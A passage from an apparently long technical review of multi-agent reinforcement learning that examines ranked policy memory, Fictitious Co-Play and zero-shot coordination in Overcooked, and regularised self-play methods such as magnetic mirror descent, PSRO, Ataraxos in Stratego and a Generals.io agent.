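The thesis attributes the poor results of unranked sampling to the many weak policies in the memory. This is plausible, but the evidence is inconsistent. According to the text, heuristic fictitious self-play can do well in Pure Coordination and the Prisoners' Dilemma because the returns of stored policies are more evenly spread there. But the caption of the relevant histograms lists both games among those with a long tail, and the method did poorly in both in the main results.

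### From 402% to 818%

The first version of the paper, from October 2022, reports that ranked policy memory improved on MAPPO by "up to around 402% on average" over six scenarios. The abstract of the conference version, which Qiu and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2023, gives an average gain of 818%. The figures most likely differ because the conference version used a different set of scenarios, since the thesis chapter based on it covers 17. The thesis gives neither percentage.

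Both figures are hard to interpret because they average percentage gains, and some of the baselines were close to zero. Suppose MAPPO earned 0.05 in Pure Coordination and 9 in the Prisoners' Dilemma (both numbers are invented). Ranked policy memory's returns of 0.76 and 10.56 would then be gains of 1,420% and 17%, or 719% on average. If MAPPO had instead earned 0.10 in Pure Coordination, a small difference in a game where returns of 4.4 are possible, the average gain would be 339%.

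Leibo and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling scores so that the worst agent in a scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1. The worst is often an agent that plays randomly, and the best is often one trained in the test scenario. The thesis results look more modest when compared with an agent trained in the test scenario. Ranked policy memory earned between 7% and 22% of that agent's return in the three Pure Coordination scenarios, and between 25% and 61% in the Prisoners' Dilemma.

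### A high return is not the same as skill

Ranked policy memory treats return as a measure of skill, but return also depends on the other players. In this version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, two cooperators who meet earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 4. The agents share one network, so a policy that has learned to defect mostly meets other defectors when the program measures its return. It earns little and goes into a low rank, possibly alongside policies that can barely find the resources, even though defecting is the best reply to the seven cooperative strangers in the first test scenario.

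Policies that behave differently can also earn equal returns. In Pure Coordination, a group that always collects red earns as much as one that always collects blue, so both would go into the same rank. As in MacQueen and Wright's matching game, the memory may also contain skilled players of only one colour, which makes the large benefit of ranks in Pure Coordination somewhat surprising. Ranked sampling may help by giving more games to policies from the middle of training, before the group has settled on a colour.

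Qiu and colleagues cite the growth of the memory as evidence of diversity. In Stag Hunt, the number of ranks rose steadily to more than 20, and late in training the stored policies covered returns from 0 to 14. But a new rank appears whenever returns reach a new level, so the number of ranks would grow in any successful run. This growth shows that the memory contains policies of many strengths, which is useful, but not that they play in many styles. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the method could be extended by grouping policies by other features of their behaviour.

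The method also has no convergence guarantee. Even a perfect learner would be well prepared only for groups in which every rank is equally common. Such a mixture may not be an equilibrium. It also may not resemble the strangers in a test, which matters more because the stated aim is to cope with strangers.

Qiu also limits the method to symmetric games with interchangeable agents, because the program can give any stored policy to any player. This makes sense only if all players have the same role.

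### Learning from games the current policy did not play

In half the games in these experiments, stored policies replace every player, including the learner, so the current policy has to learn from games it did not play in. In most other methods that use past policies, the learner plays against stored opponents.

PPO, on which MAPPO is based, is an on-policy method, which means that it expects data from the current policy or one very close to it. For each recorded action it maximises

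$$\min\bigl(\eta A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\eta,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\bigr), \qquad \eta = \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $A$ is the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected. The ratio $\eta$ compares the action's probability under the policy being trained with its probability under an older one. When the data comes from a recent policy, $\eta$ is close to 1, and the clipping limits the size of each update.

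This rule works less well on data from a much older policy. Suppose an early policy picked up a hare item half the time in some situation, and the current policy would do so 1% of the time. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the early policy, then $\eta = 0.01/0.5 = 0.02$. If the action turned out well, it has only one-fiftieth of the influence on the update that it would have with $\eta = 1$. The current policy therefore learns least from the behaviour it has abandoned, which is the new information the memory is meant to provide. If $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is instead the current policy before the update, the ratio stays near 1, but the rule treats the early policy's actions as if the current policy had chosen them.

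Neither version corrects for what happened later in the game. A beginner may waste the opportunity a good action creates, making the action look worse than it would be for a skilled player. Agents in the experiments learned despite these problems, perhaps because the other half of the data comes from the current policy. None of the experiments tests a variant in which the learner always keeps at least one place.

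### A rerun in 2025

*Bidirectional Distillation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative later test. It compares ranked policy memory with plain MAPPO, uniform sampling from all current and past policies, and the paper's own method, BiDist, in 25 scenarios across five games. The paper rescales the returns in each scenario so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1. The table averages the results over the five scenarios for each game.

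| Game | MAPPO | Uniform sampling | Ranked memory | BiDist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Coordination | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Coop Mining | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Chicken | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Coins | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Prisoners' Dilemma | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Ranked policy memory again helped in Pure Coordination, where it beat MAPPO in all five scenarios. Elsewhere the original advantage mostly disappeared. It beat MAPPO in only 10 of the 25 scenarios and in none of the Chicken scenarios, although Chicken had been its clearest success in 2022. In Coop Mining, where players can mine iron alone or gold together for a higher reward, both methods that used past policies did much worse than MAPPO. Sampling by rank did slightly better than uniform sampling, winning in 17 scenarios, with an average difference of about 0.04.

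This seriously challenges the claim that ranked policy memory improves MAPPO in general, but it does not directly contradict the earlier results. Feng and colleagues used different versions of some games and kept the default settings from the original papers. Qiu and colleagues had published no value of $\psi$ for Coop Mining or Coins, and a poor value can give worse results than using no ranks. Feng and colleagues were also promoting a competing method, which they may have tuned more carefully.

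Their explanation is that past policies cover only behaviour the training run has already produced. If all the agents learned to play dove in Chicken, the memory may contain hardly any competent hawks, and no sampling rule can supply them. BiDist addresses this with one extra network that stands in for unfamiliar agents. Training switches at regular intervals between making this network imitate the current policy and making it choose differently. In each game, some agents use the extra network while at least one uses the current policy.

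BiDist had the best score in 22 of the 25 scenarios. These results are more convincing than the theory behind the method. The theory shows that a bound on an agent's errors shrinks as its training situations get closer to those in the test, assuming the agent already acts perfectly in training. It does not prove that the method brings them closer, and pushing the extra network away from familiar behaviour may not move it towards anything a real stranger would do.

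Two of the ablations, both in Pure Coordination, bear on ranked policy memory. In one, every agent used the extra network and none used the current policy. Results got much worse, which supports the concern about learning from games the current policy did not play. In the other, the extra network only imitated the current policy, lagging a few updates behind it, and was not pushed away from it. Agents trained with this single network did about as well as those trained with the whole ranked memory.

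Feng and colleagues cite two other ways of choosing past policies. One builds a pool of policies that vary in their attitudes to risk as well as their performance, and the other selects agents by how predictable their behaviour is. Ranked policy memory is still used as a baseline, for example in *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025), which trains a single agent to adapt to unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

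## Partners saved at different stages of training: Overcooked

Ranked policy memory takes all its partners from one training run, so if that run settles on one way of coordinating, the memory will contain few partners that coordinate differently. This matters most in games where all players receive the same reward. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives a small example. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. An agent that trains with a copy of itself can settle on any of the nine and score 1 every time. But if two separate runs each settle on one of the nine arbitrarily, their agents match only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would do much better with the 0.9 lever, which is the only one that stands out.

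All ten matching choices are equilibria, because a player who switches alone gets nothing. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, it matters which equilibrium each player has learned, and self-play gives no reason to prefer the one a stranger would choose. The players therefore learn a private convention, which works only with partners who share it.

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why more self-play doesn't help. In a zero-sum game, each player keeps looking for ways to exploit the other, which produces new situations to learn from. But once two cooperating players have found matching strategies, neither gains by trying anything else.

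An easy way to test for private conventions is *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) uses it as a stand-in for tests with people. *Zero-shot coordination* is the ability to cooperate with a new partner without practicing together first.

### Fictitious Co-Play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, proposed a method with two stages:

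1. Train 32 agents separately by current-policy self-play, with a different random seed for each. Save a checkpoint every 10 million steps of a billion-step run, then keep three per run: the untrained network, the checkpoint whose reward is closest to half the final reward, and the finished agent.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train one new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each game.

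If $\pi_{i,k}$ is checkpoint $k$ from run $i$ and $J$ is the average shared return, the new agent maximises

$$\frac{1}{96}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\ \sum_{k\,\in\,\{\text{start, middle, end}\}} J(\pi, \pi_{i,k})$$

Partners trained from different seeds should learn different conventions, and partners saved at different stages of training should differ in skill. The earlier checkpoints require no extra training, because each run already passes through those stages.

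Fictitious Co-Play takes its name from fictitious self-play, but it uses old policies to vary the partners rather than to prevent cycling. All the partners come from runs other than the learner's. Because they stay fixed, only the learner can adapt, and its network has a memory that lets it respond to what a partner did earlier in the game. The drawback is that later training can't add a kind of partner that the first stage failed to produce.

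### Cooking with unfamiliar agents

Strouse and colleagues tested the method in a version of the Overcooked environment that Carroll and colleagues introduced. Two cooks put three tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. The five kitchens pose different problems. In one, the cooks must walk round a ring in the same direction or they block each other. In another, a wall separates them, and one has to pass ingredients to the other.

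The three baselines were an agent trained by self-play, an agent from a population of 32 that trained with each other, and an agent trained with a model that imitates human players. Carroll and colleagues had found that this last approach worked well with people. Fictitious Co-Play made more deliveries than any of the three, whether its partner was a separate model of human play, a varied set of self-play agents or an untrained network. With the human model as partner, it beat even the agent that had trained with such a model, although it had never done so itself.

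Strouse and colleagues then tried different pools of partners. One kept only the fully trained agents. Others also varied the partners' networks, giving only some of them memory and making some much narrower. The table gives average deliveries per game over five training runs.

| Partners in training | With human model | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, middle and end | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
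| End only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Start, middle and end; varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| End only; varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Removing the earlier checkpoints cut deliveries with the human model by more than half. Varying the networks partly made up for this loss but added nothing when the earlier checkpoints were present.

### Variety of skill or variety of convention?

The end-only pool still contains 32 separately trained agents with whatever conventions they had when training finished, but it lacks the less skilled partners. The large drop therefore suggests that conventions from many seeds are not enough, and that variety in skill accounts for much of the full pool's advantage.

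A separate test of pool size shows that the benefit of earlier checkpoints does not come simply from having more partners. An agent trained with 12 partners, three checkpoints from each of four runs, made 8.4 deliveries with the human model, compared with 4.7 for the agent trained with 32 finished partners. Increasing the number of runs to 32 raised the figure to 10.6, but 128 runs raised it only to 10.8, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

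These tests do not fully separate skill from convention. A half-trained agent may have habits that it later abandons, so removing it can also remove a convention. The ablation also drops the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it does not show which matters more. The tests lack a useful comparison with a pool of all three checkpoints from a single run, which would vary skill while keeping the seed fixed.

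The results with untrained partners are the least surprising, because the full method trained with such partners and the end-only version did not. The human model is a fairer test because neither version trained with it.

### Playing with people

Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with a changing sequence of agents and kitchens, and earned 10 cents per dish delivered. The average bonus was $6.74, which works out to about 3.4 dishes per game across all the agents.

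Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent made the most deliveries on average. The agent led the one trained with a human model by 7.8 standard errors, the one from the jointly trained population by 8.2 and the self-play agent by 12.3. It also clearly beat the version trained without earlier checkpoints, so the main result of the ablation held with real people.

After every two games, participants said which partner they preferred. They favoured Fictitious Co-Play over every alternative, though its advantage over the agent trained with a human model was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). In two of the five kitchens, participants sometimes preferred other agents.

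The agent's behaviour helps explain the results. It spent more time moving than the other agents in four of the five kitchens, which suggests it got stuck behind its partner less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me". In kitchens with two pots, it used both almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

The method still assumes that people want what the game rewards. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is the efficient choice, so self-play produces a pool of partners that make only onion soup. When a human tries to make tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent spoils the plan. Adding less skilled onion cooks to the pool would not fix this, because it would still lack a partner with a different goal.

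### Unfamiliar situations or clashing conventions?

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, dispute what the original Overcooked measures. They argue that most failures with strangers happen because a partner's slightly different movements lead to situations the agent has never seen. To test this, they trained ten agents by self-play and recorded positions from games between them. They then trained ten agents by self-play starting from such positions, and kept collecting new ones during training.

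| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with itself | Ordinary self-play: with other runs | Varied starting positions: with other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

In two kitchens, agents from separate runs already cooperated without trouble. In the other three, varying the starting positions removed much of the difficulty, although the agents never practised with a different partner. Conventions may still matter in the ring, where agents trained with varied starting positions averaged 269 with themselves but only 198 with each other. The starting positions also came from games among the agents later tested together, which may have prepared them unusually well for those partners.

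This finding suggests another reading of the ablation by Strouse and colleagues. An untrained cook stands in the way and leaves objects in odd places, so early checkpoints may help mainly by exposing the learner to unusual situations. If so, the learner might need to know little about its weak partners' strategies.

Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which this kind of exposure is not enough. Only one cook can see which recipe to prepare, and the other has to work it out from a signal, the partner's choice of ingredients or feedback after a delivery. Fictitious Co-Play had the best cross-play score of the four methods in four of the six kitchens, but its scores were low, ranging from 1 to 46, while self-play agents paired with themselves scored between 145 and 195. The researchers note that their partner pool was relatively small and a larger one might do better.

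A navigation game gives stronger evidence that seeds and checkpoints can miss important conventions. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, by Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), four agents start in the middle of a grid and must each reach a different goal, so there are 24 ways to assign agents to goals. Fictitious Co-Play averaged 987 when the agents came from the same run, but 236 when they came from different runs. Ordinary self-play fell from 990 to 77, so the pool of partners helped but covered far too few of the possible assignments.

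Kang and colleagues' own method penalises partners for approaching certain positions, which forces them to find other routes and assignments. The main agent trains with these partners and with copies of itself. It scored 982 with its own copies and 957 with agents from other runs. The researchers tuned their method separately for each environment, which may have given it an advantage but is unlikely to explain such a large difference on its own.

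People also follow more than one convention. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents CoMeDi, which looks for partners that cooperate badly with those already in the pool, on the assumption that such partners follow different conventions. In its Overcooked user study, the usual self-play convention was a good guide in only half of the situations where conventions mattered. Agents that had learned several conventions could handle more of these situations.

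### Designing the partners

If random seeds produce too little variety, a developer can specify the strategies directly. In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to describe distinct ways of playing a game and then write a program for each. In Overcooked, a partner that follows one of these programs might only carry onions to the pot.

They tested the resulting agent with four hand-written partners that it had not trained with. With its worst partner, it scored an average of 31.2, while Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. The Fictitious Co-Play agent had learned to collect and serve soup but relied on its partner to carry onions to the pot. The new agent divided its work among all the tasks. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 44.6 across five runs. The test partners were also specialists much like those the language model had been asked to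 invent. In a food-gathering game, the two methods' worst results were almost equal.

Another approach keeps the old kind of pool but improves how the agent uses it. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) builds its pools from 12 runs with three checkpoints each, and trains an agent called TALENTS to infer its partner's strategy during play. A later paper, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), reports that TALENTS had the best average score of the methods tested, ahead of a plain best response to the pool. In the earlier paper, however, a plain best response did better in the kitchen with a dividing wall.

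### Varying the kitchen

Jha and colleagues train one agent by current-policy self-play, without a partner pool, across a huge number of randomly generated kitchens, so it cannot rely on a routine that fits only one layout. In a study with 80 people, this agent scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens, although only Fictitious Co-Play had trained in them. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero with new partners.

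E3T, another method that doesn't use past policies, adds random actions to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict what its partner will do. It scored highest with people, but participants rated Jha and colleagues' agent as more adaptable and less frustrating, and that agent collided with them less often.

Agents trained in varied kitchens can still develop private conventions. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in a game where two players must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play with varied goal positions coped well with new positions but did worse with new partners. When both were new, they earned about half as much as agents trained with both varied.

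Their combined method creates partners as Fictitious Co-Play does, from several seeds and early, middle and late checkpoints, but trains both the partners and the final agent across many kitchens. In Overcooked games with 73 people, it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play and the method of Jha and colleagues, even though it had never trained in the test kitchens. Past checkpoints are therefore still part of one of the strongest recent methods, but how much they contribute is unknown. The agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, and removing that component clearly lowered its cross-play scores.

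### Programs written for strangers

The largest improvement on the *OvercookedV2* kitchens came from a method with no partner pool. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a game and up to two hours to write a program that would cooperate with independently written programs. No run had access to programs from other runs. The models improved each program by testing it with a copy of itself, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 also wrote alternative partners to test its program against. Across the six kitchens, the average scores of Fable's programs with programs from its other runs ranged from 130 to 218, compared with the 1 to 46 that Gessler and colleagues reported for Fictitious Co-Play.

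Some of the programs signal a convention, detect when the partner departs from it and switch to another, which a fixed routine could not do. Programs written by different language models also worked well together, so the results are less likely to depend on quirks of one model.

The comparison is still uneven because separate runs of a language model share knowledge from their original training, while Fictitious Co-Play agents start from random networks and have no common background to help them choose the same convention. People also share a background, so this may be an advantage in practice, but Chirra and colleagues did not test the programs with people in Overcooked. They also argue that a varied pool of test partners need not resemble the partners an agent will meet.

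## Methods that train only against the current policy: exploitability tests, Stratego and Generals.io

Several of the best recent programs for two-player zero-sum games trained only against their current policy, even though fictitious play has its strongest guarantees in these games and stored opponents should therefore be hardest to do without. Their developers kept this simplest choice of opponent and controlled how the policy changes after each batch of games.

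### How regularisation damps cycling

*Regularisation* here means adding a penalty that pulls a policy towards some reference policy. Magnetic mirror descent, which Samuel Sokota and several co-authors introduced in 2023, uses two such penalties. Rudolph and colleagues give its update at a single decision as

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\Bigl[\,\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\,D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Bigr]$$

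Here $q(a)$ is the player's expected return after action $a$. The KL divergence, $D(\pi\,\|\,\rho) = \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\rho(a)}$, measures how far $\pi$ is from $\rho$ and is zero if they are the same.

- The first term favours actions with a high expected return. On its own, it would make the policy jump straight to a best response.
- The second term pulls the policy towards $\rho$, called the *magnet*. This is often the policy that gives every action the same probability. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull.
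- The third term keeps the new policy close to the current one. The smaller the step size $\eta$, the less the policy can change in one update.

Rock-paper-scissors shows how the terms interact. Suppose both players use the same policy, the magnet is the even mixture, and the policy is already close to it. Each update moves the policy a little way round the mixture, and multiplies its distance from the mixture by about

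$$\frac{\sqrt{1+\eta^2/3}}{1+\alpha\eta}$$

The numerator is always above 1, because each player responds to what the other did before the update. The denominator comes from the magnet.

| Magnet strength $\alpha$ | Step size $\eta$ | Change in distance per update | Path of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | × 1.0017 | Spirals outwards |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | × 0.9967 | Spirals inwards |
| 0.05 | 1 | × 1.10 | Spirals outwards |

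With the middle setting, 1,000 updates reduce the distance to about 4% of its initial value. The same magnet fails with steps ten times larger, so the two coefficients have to be chosen together.

The even mixture is the equilibrium in rock-paper-scissors but not in most games, where a constant pull towards it keeps the policy from reaching equilibrium. If the updates converge, each action's probability is proportional to $\rho(a)\,e^{q(a)/\alpha}$. With an even magnet, an action worth 0.1 less than another gets 14% as much probability when $\alpha = 0.05$ and about 0.005% as much when $\alpha = 0.01$. Developers therefore tend to start with a strong magnet and large steps, then reduce both during training.

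PPO has a counterpart to each of the three terms. It makes actions with good results more likely, and its clipping limits the size of each update. Many versions also add an *entropy bonus*, a reward for spreading probability over several actions. Entropy is $H(\pi) = -\sum_a \pi(a)\log\pi(a)$, and with $n$ actions the divergence from the even mixture is $\log n - H(\pi)$, so an entropy bonus is equivalent to using the even mixture as the magnet.

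Because of this resemblance, Rudolph and colleagues suspected that PPO had done badly in earlier comparisons mainly because it was poorly tuned. Seven widely used libraries set the entropy coefficient to between 0 and 0.01 by default, but Rudolph and colleagues found in their experiments that values between 0.05 and 0.2 gave the lowest average exploitability.

### Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

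Rudolph and colleagues compared these policy-gradient methods with neural fictitious self-play and with *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO, the family that includes the Nash-weighted pool of Hernandez and colleagues. PSRO grew out of *double oracle*, a method from 2003 that repeats these steps:

1. Work out the average return of each of player 1's stored policies against each of player 2's, and enter the results in a payoff table.
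2. Find a Nash equilibrium of this table. Its probabilities become the sampling rule.
3. Find a best response to each player's equilibrium mixture and add it to that player's pool.
4. Stop when neither best response does better than the mixture it would join.

PSRO adapts this to large games. It uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses, and the developer can replace the equilibrium in step 2 with another way of weighting the pool. Equal weights give fictitious play, since a uniform draw from the pool is the average policy. With all the weight on the newest policy, training cycles endlessly through rock, paper and scissors.

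Equilibrium weights can save a lot of training. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose the pool starts with rock. The best response is paper, and the equilibrium of a game with only rock and paper is to always play paper. The best response to that is scissors. With all three signs in the pool, the equilibrium is the even mixture, which has zero exploitability. Fictitious play still has an exploitability of 0.18 after eleven rounds.

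Larger games can require many more policies, and each needs its own reinforcement-learning run. The payoff table also grows quickly. Rudolph and colleagues played 1,000 games per entry, a setting they took from a standard software library. At that setting, a table with 20 policies per player takes 400,000 games to fill.

One variant of these methods, online double oracle, gradually adjusts the weights of the policies in its pool but makes them equal again whenever a new policy joins. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives a new policy the weight it would have earned had it been there from the start. This doesn't require replaying earlier rounds, because a policy's total payoff against the opponent's earlier mixtures equals its payoff against their average times the number of rounds. If two old policies have weights of 2 and 1 and the new policy would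 have earned a weight of 3, their probabilities become 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 instead of 1/3 each. In matrix games, small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, a version that discounts this reconstructed history could reach substantially lower exploitability in a limited number of rounds, given a suitable discount.

### Seven algorithms on five games

Researchers had usually measured exploitability in very small games such as Leduc, which has 936 information states. In larger games they mostly relied on matches between agents, whose results are hard to interpret in a non-transitive game. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in less than two minutes for five games, each with between 6 million and 27 million information states.

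Four of the five games are classical and "abrupt" versions of two board games with hidden moves. In phantom tic-tac-toe, players cannot see each other's marks. In dark hex, players try to connect opposite sides of a 3×3 board without seeing each other's pieces. A player who chooses an occupied cell tries again in the classical version but loses the turn in the abrupt version. The fifth game is liar's dice, in which each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice and the players take turns bidding on the total number of dice showing a particular face.

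Rudolph and colleagues tested seven algorithms. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the best five combinations in each case with ten new seeds, adding 1,750 runs. Using new seeds matters because the best of 50 results is partly luck. Each of the 7,000 runs lasted 10 million steps, and together they took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

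| Algorithm | Approach | Exploitability compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, phasic policy gradient, magnetic mirror descent | Current-policy self-play with regularisation | Lowest overall, and roughly equal to one another |
| R-NaD | Regularised self-play, developed for Stratego | Close in some cases, usually higher |
| Neural fictitious self-play | Average of past best responses | Close in some cases, usually higher |
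| PSRO | Equilibrium among stored policies | Mostly uncompetitive |
| ESCHER | Counterfactual regret minimisation | Uncompetitive in every game |

Matches between the best agents gave a similar ranking. PSRO's only successes were in classical dark hex, where some settings reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds and failed with others. In each of the four board games, at least half of the PSRO settings ended with an exploitability of about 0.99 or more. The maximum is 1, at which a worst-case opponent wins every game.

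Rudolph and colleagues also tried giving each of PSRO's best responses 20 times as much training, but results got worse. In abrupt dark hex, exploitability for the best tenth of settings rose from 0.75 to 0.93. A likely reason is that training each policy for longer left time for fewer policies within the 10 million steps.

Poor learning only partly explains why stored policies did badly, because fictitious play converges slowly even with exact best responses. Rudolph and colleagues ran it that way, without neural networks. After 512 rounds in three of the board games, its exploitability was between about 190 and 800 times that of a modern form of counterfactual regret minimisation. The exception was classical dark hex, where the first player has a simple strategy that always wins. Fictitious play would eventually reach low exploitability, but few projects could train even 512 good best responses.

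The experiment is the best evidence against the need for past policies, but its authors do not consider their hypothesis proven. Four of the five games are very similar. They tested only the original versions of neural fictitious self-play and PSRO, although dozens of variants exist. All the algorithms also appeared to be still improving after 10 million steps, so a longer test might change their ranking.

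The choice of settings may also have favoured policy gradients. Their default entropy coefficient, 0.05, came from earlier work on magnetic mirror descent in similar games. The defaults for neural fictitious self-play, including a learning rate of 0.01, came from a Leduc example. The search ranged from one-eighth to eight times each default, so the lowest learning rate tested for neural fictitious self-play was five times PPO's default. Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge that good settings for the other methods may lie outside this range.

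The games are also short, and random play soon reaches a win or a loss. Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* that such benchmarks involve little or no hard exploration. If an agent must make a long sequence of correct moves before it faces any strategic choice, regularised self-play may never reach that choice. Lanier and colleagues therefore start some training games from positions recorded in skilled play.

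This causes a problem when information is hidden. For example, if the recorded poker hands include unusually many strong hands, a player who trains on them will expect opponents to hold strong cards too often. Lanier and colleagues reduce the problem by telling the network which kind of start each game had during training, and always telling it during testing that the game had the ordinary start.

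### Ataraxos in Stratego

Stratego is a much harder test of hidden information. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than $10^{33}$ possible ways, and an opponent learns what a piece is only when it fights. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, the first program to beat the best human players by a clear margin.

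One neural network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Both learn from self-play. The move network's loss includes the two penalties from magnetic mirror descent, one for differing from the policy that collected the data and one for differing from a "magnet" policy. The magnet chooses a movable piece at random and then one of its legal moves at random, so pieces with more legal moves are not chosen more often.

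At training iteration $n$, the magnet's coefficient is $0.05/n^{0.3}$, which falls to about 0.002 over roughly 40,000 iterations. The learning rate drops from $10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-6}$. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the magnet too slowly held back the agent's playing strength. Weakening it too fast brought quick gains, but the policy then lost its randomness, stopped learning, and often became easy to exploit.

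Ataraxos played a 20-game series over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. It won 15 games, drew four and lost one. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and received a bonus for each win or draw, so he had good reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Some of this strength comes from search during play. Before each move, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces many times, plays each guess forward, and makes one more regularised update based on the results. This raised its rating by about 120 Elo points, equivalent to winning two-thirds of games against the network alone. Even without search, the network won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players in Barrage, a faster variant with eight pieces per side, although the series against Niemeijer was close,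 at 26 wins, 21 losses and 3 draws.

The Stratego run shows little sign of the forgetting that stored opponents are meant to prevent. Sokota and colleagues saved 22 checkpoints, one every 2,000 iterations, and played every pair against each other at least 2,000 times. Later checkpoints generally beat earlier ones.

The Ataraxos ablations do not show whether a pool of past policies would have helped, because none of them added such policies as opponents. They removed or changed the learning-rate schedule, the weakening of the magnet, the filtering of training data, the learned arrangements and several engineering choices. The main earlier Stratego program, DeepMind's DeepNash, also relied on regularised self-play, so Ataraxos's much lower training cost (under $8,000, against an estimated $3 million or more) is not evidence about pools either.

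### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io is an online war game in which players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture the opponent's general. Players see only their own cells and the adjacent ones. Straka and colleagues asked whether self-play against only the current policy was enough for a real-time strategy game. In that genre, AlphaStar had used a league and OpenAI Five had used a pool of past opponents.

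The Generals.io agent started from random play and never trained on human games. The same network controlled both players, and its only reward was +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It learned using PPO with an entropy bonus that shrank during training. Random players almost never find each other's general on a full-sized map, so the generals started a few cells apart and were placed farther apart as the agent improved. The final run took seven days on four GPUs.

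The agent then played on the public ladder for two months without further training. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of 1,147 rated games, including 70% of those against the highest-rated humans. In records that run a few months past that period, it beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18. The first score is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the second is less certain, since an even match would produce a score at least that good about 3% of the time.

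Straka and colleagues show that an agent can reach superhuman play in this game without a pool of past opponents, but they didn't test whether a pool would help. Their ablations cover parameter averaging, data filtering, extra rewards for territory and army size, and the schedules for the learning rate and the entropy bonus, but no run includes past opponents. Their agent beat an earlier one, which had trained in a population of three models, by 22 games to 1. The two agents also differed in their networks, rewards and use of human games, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the population.

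### A direct comparison in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* trained PPO agents for this four-player card game against three kinds of opponent, with the same entropy bonus and number of games. The larger projects lack this test, though its scale is much smaller than theirs. The table gives the agents' win rates against three scripted players.

| PPO's opponents in training | Random player | Greedy player | Strongest scripted player |
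|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| Earlier checkpoints | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| Strongest scripted player only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |

Current-policy self-play did best in every column. It even beat training against the strongest scripted player when that player was also the test opponent. According to the paper, this is because a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same few situations, so the learner sees too little of the rest.

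Current-policy self-play has only a small advantage over training against checkpoints. Each win rate comes from one training run and 1,000 test games, and gaps of one to three percentage points could easily arise by chance in the test games alone. With a second learning algorithm, its lead was wider, at about four to six points, and therefore more credible. But training lasted only 320,000 games, about half a day on a laptop, which may be too short for varied opponents to help. Scripted players are also a poor test of forgetting, because none of them plays like the agent's earlier versions.

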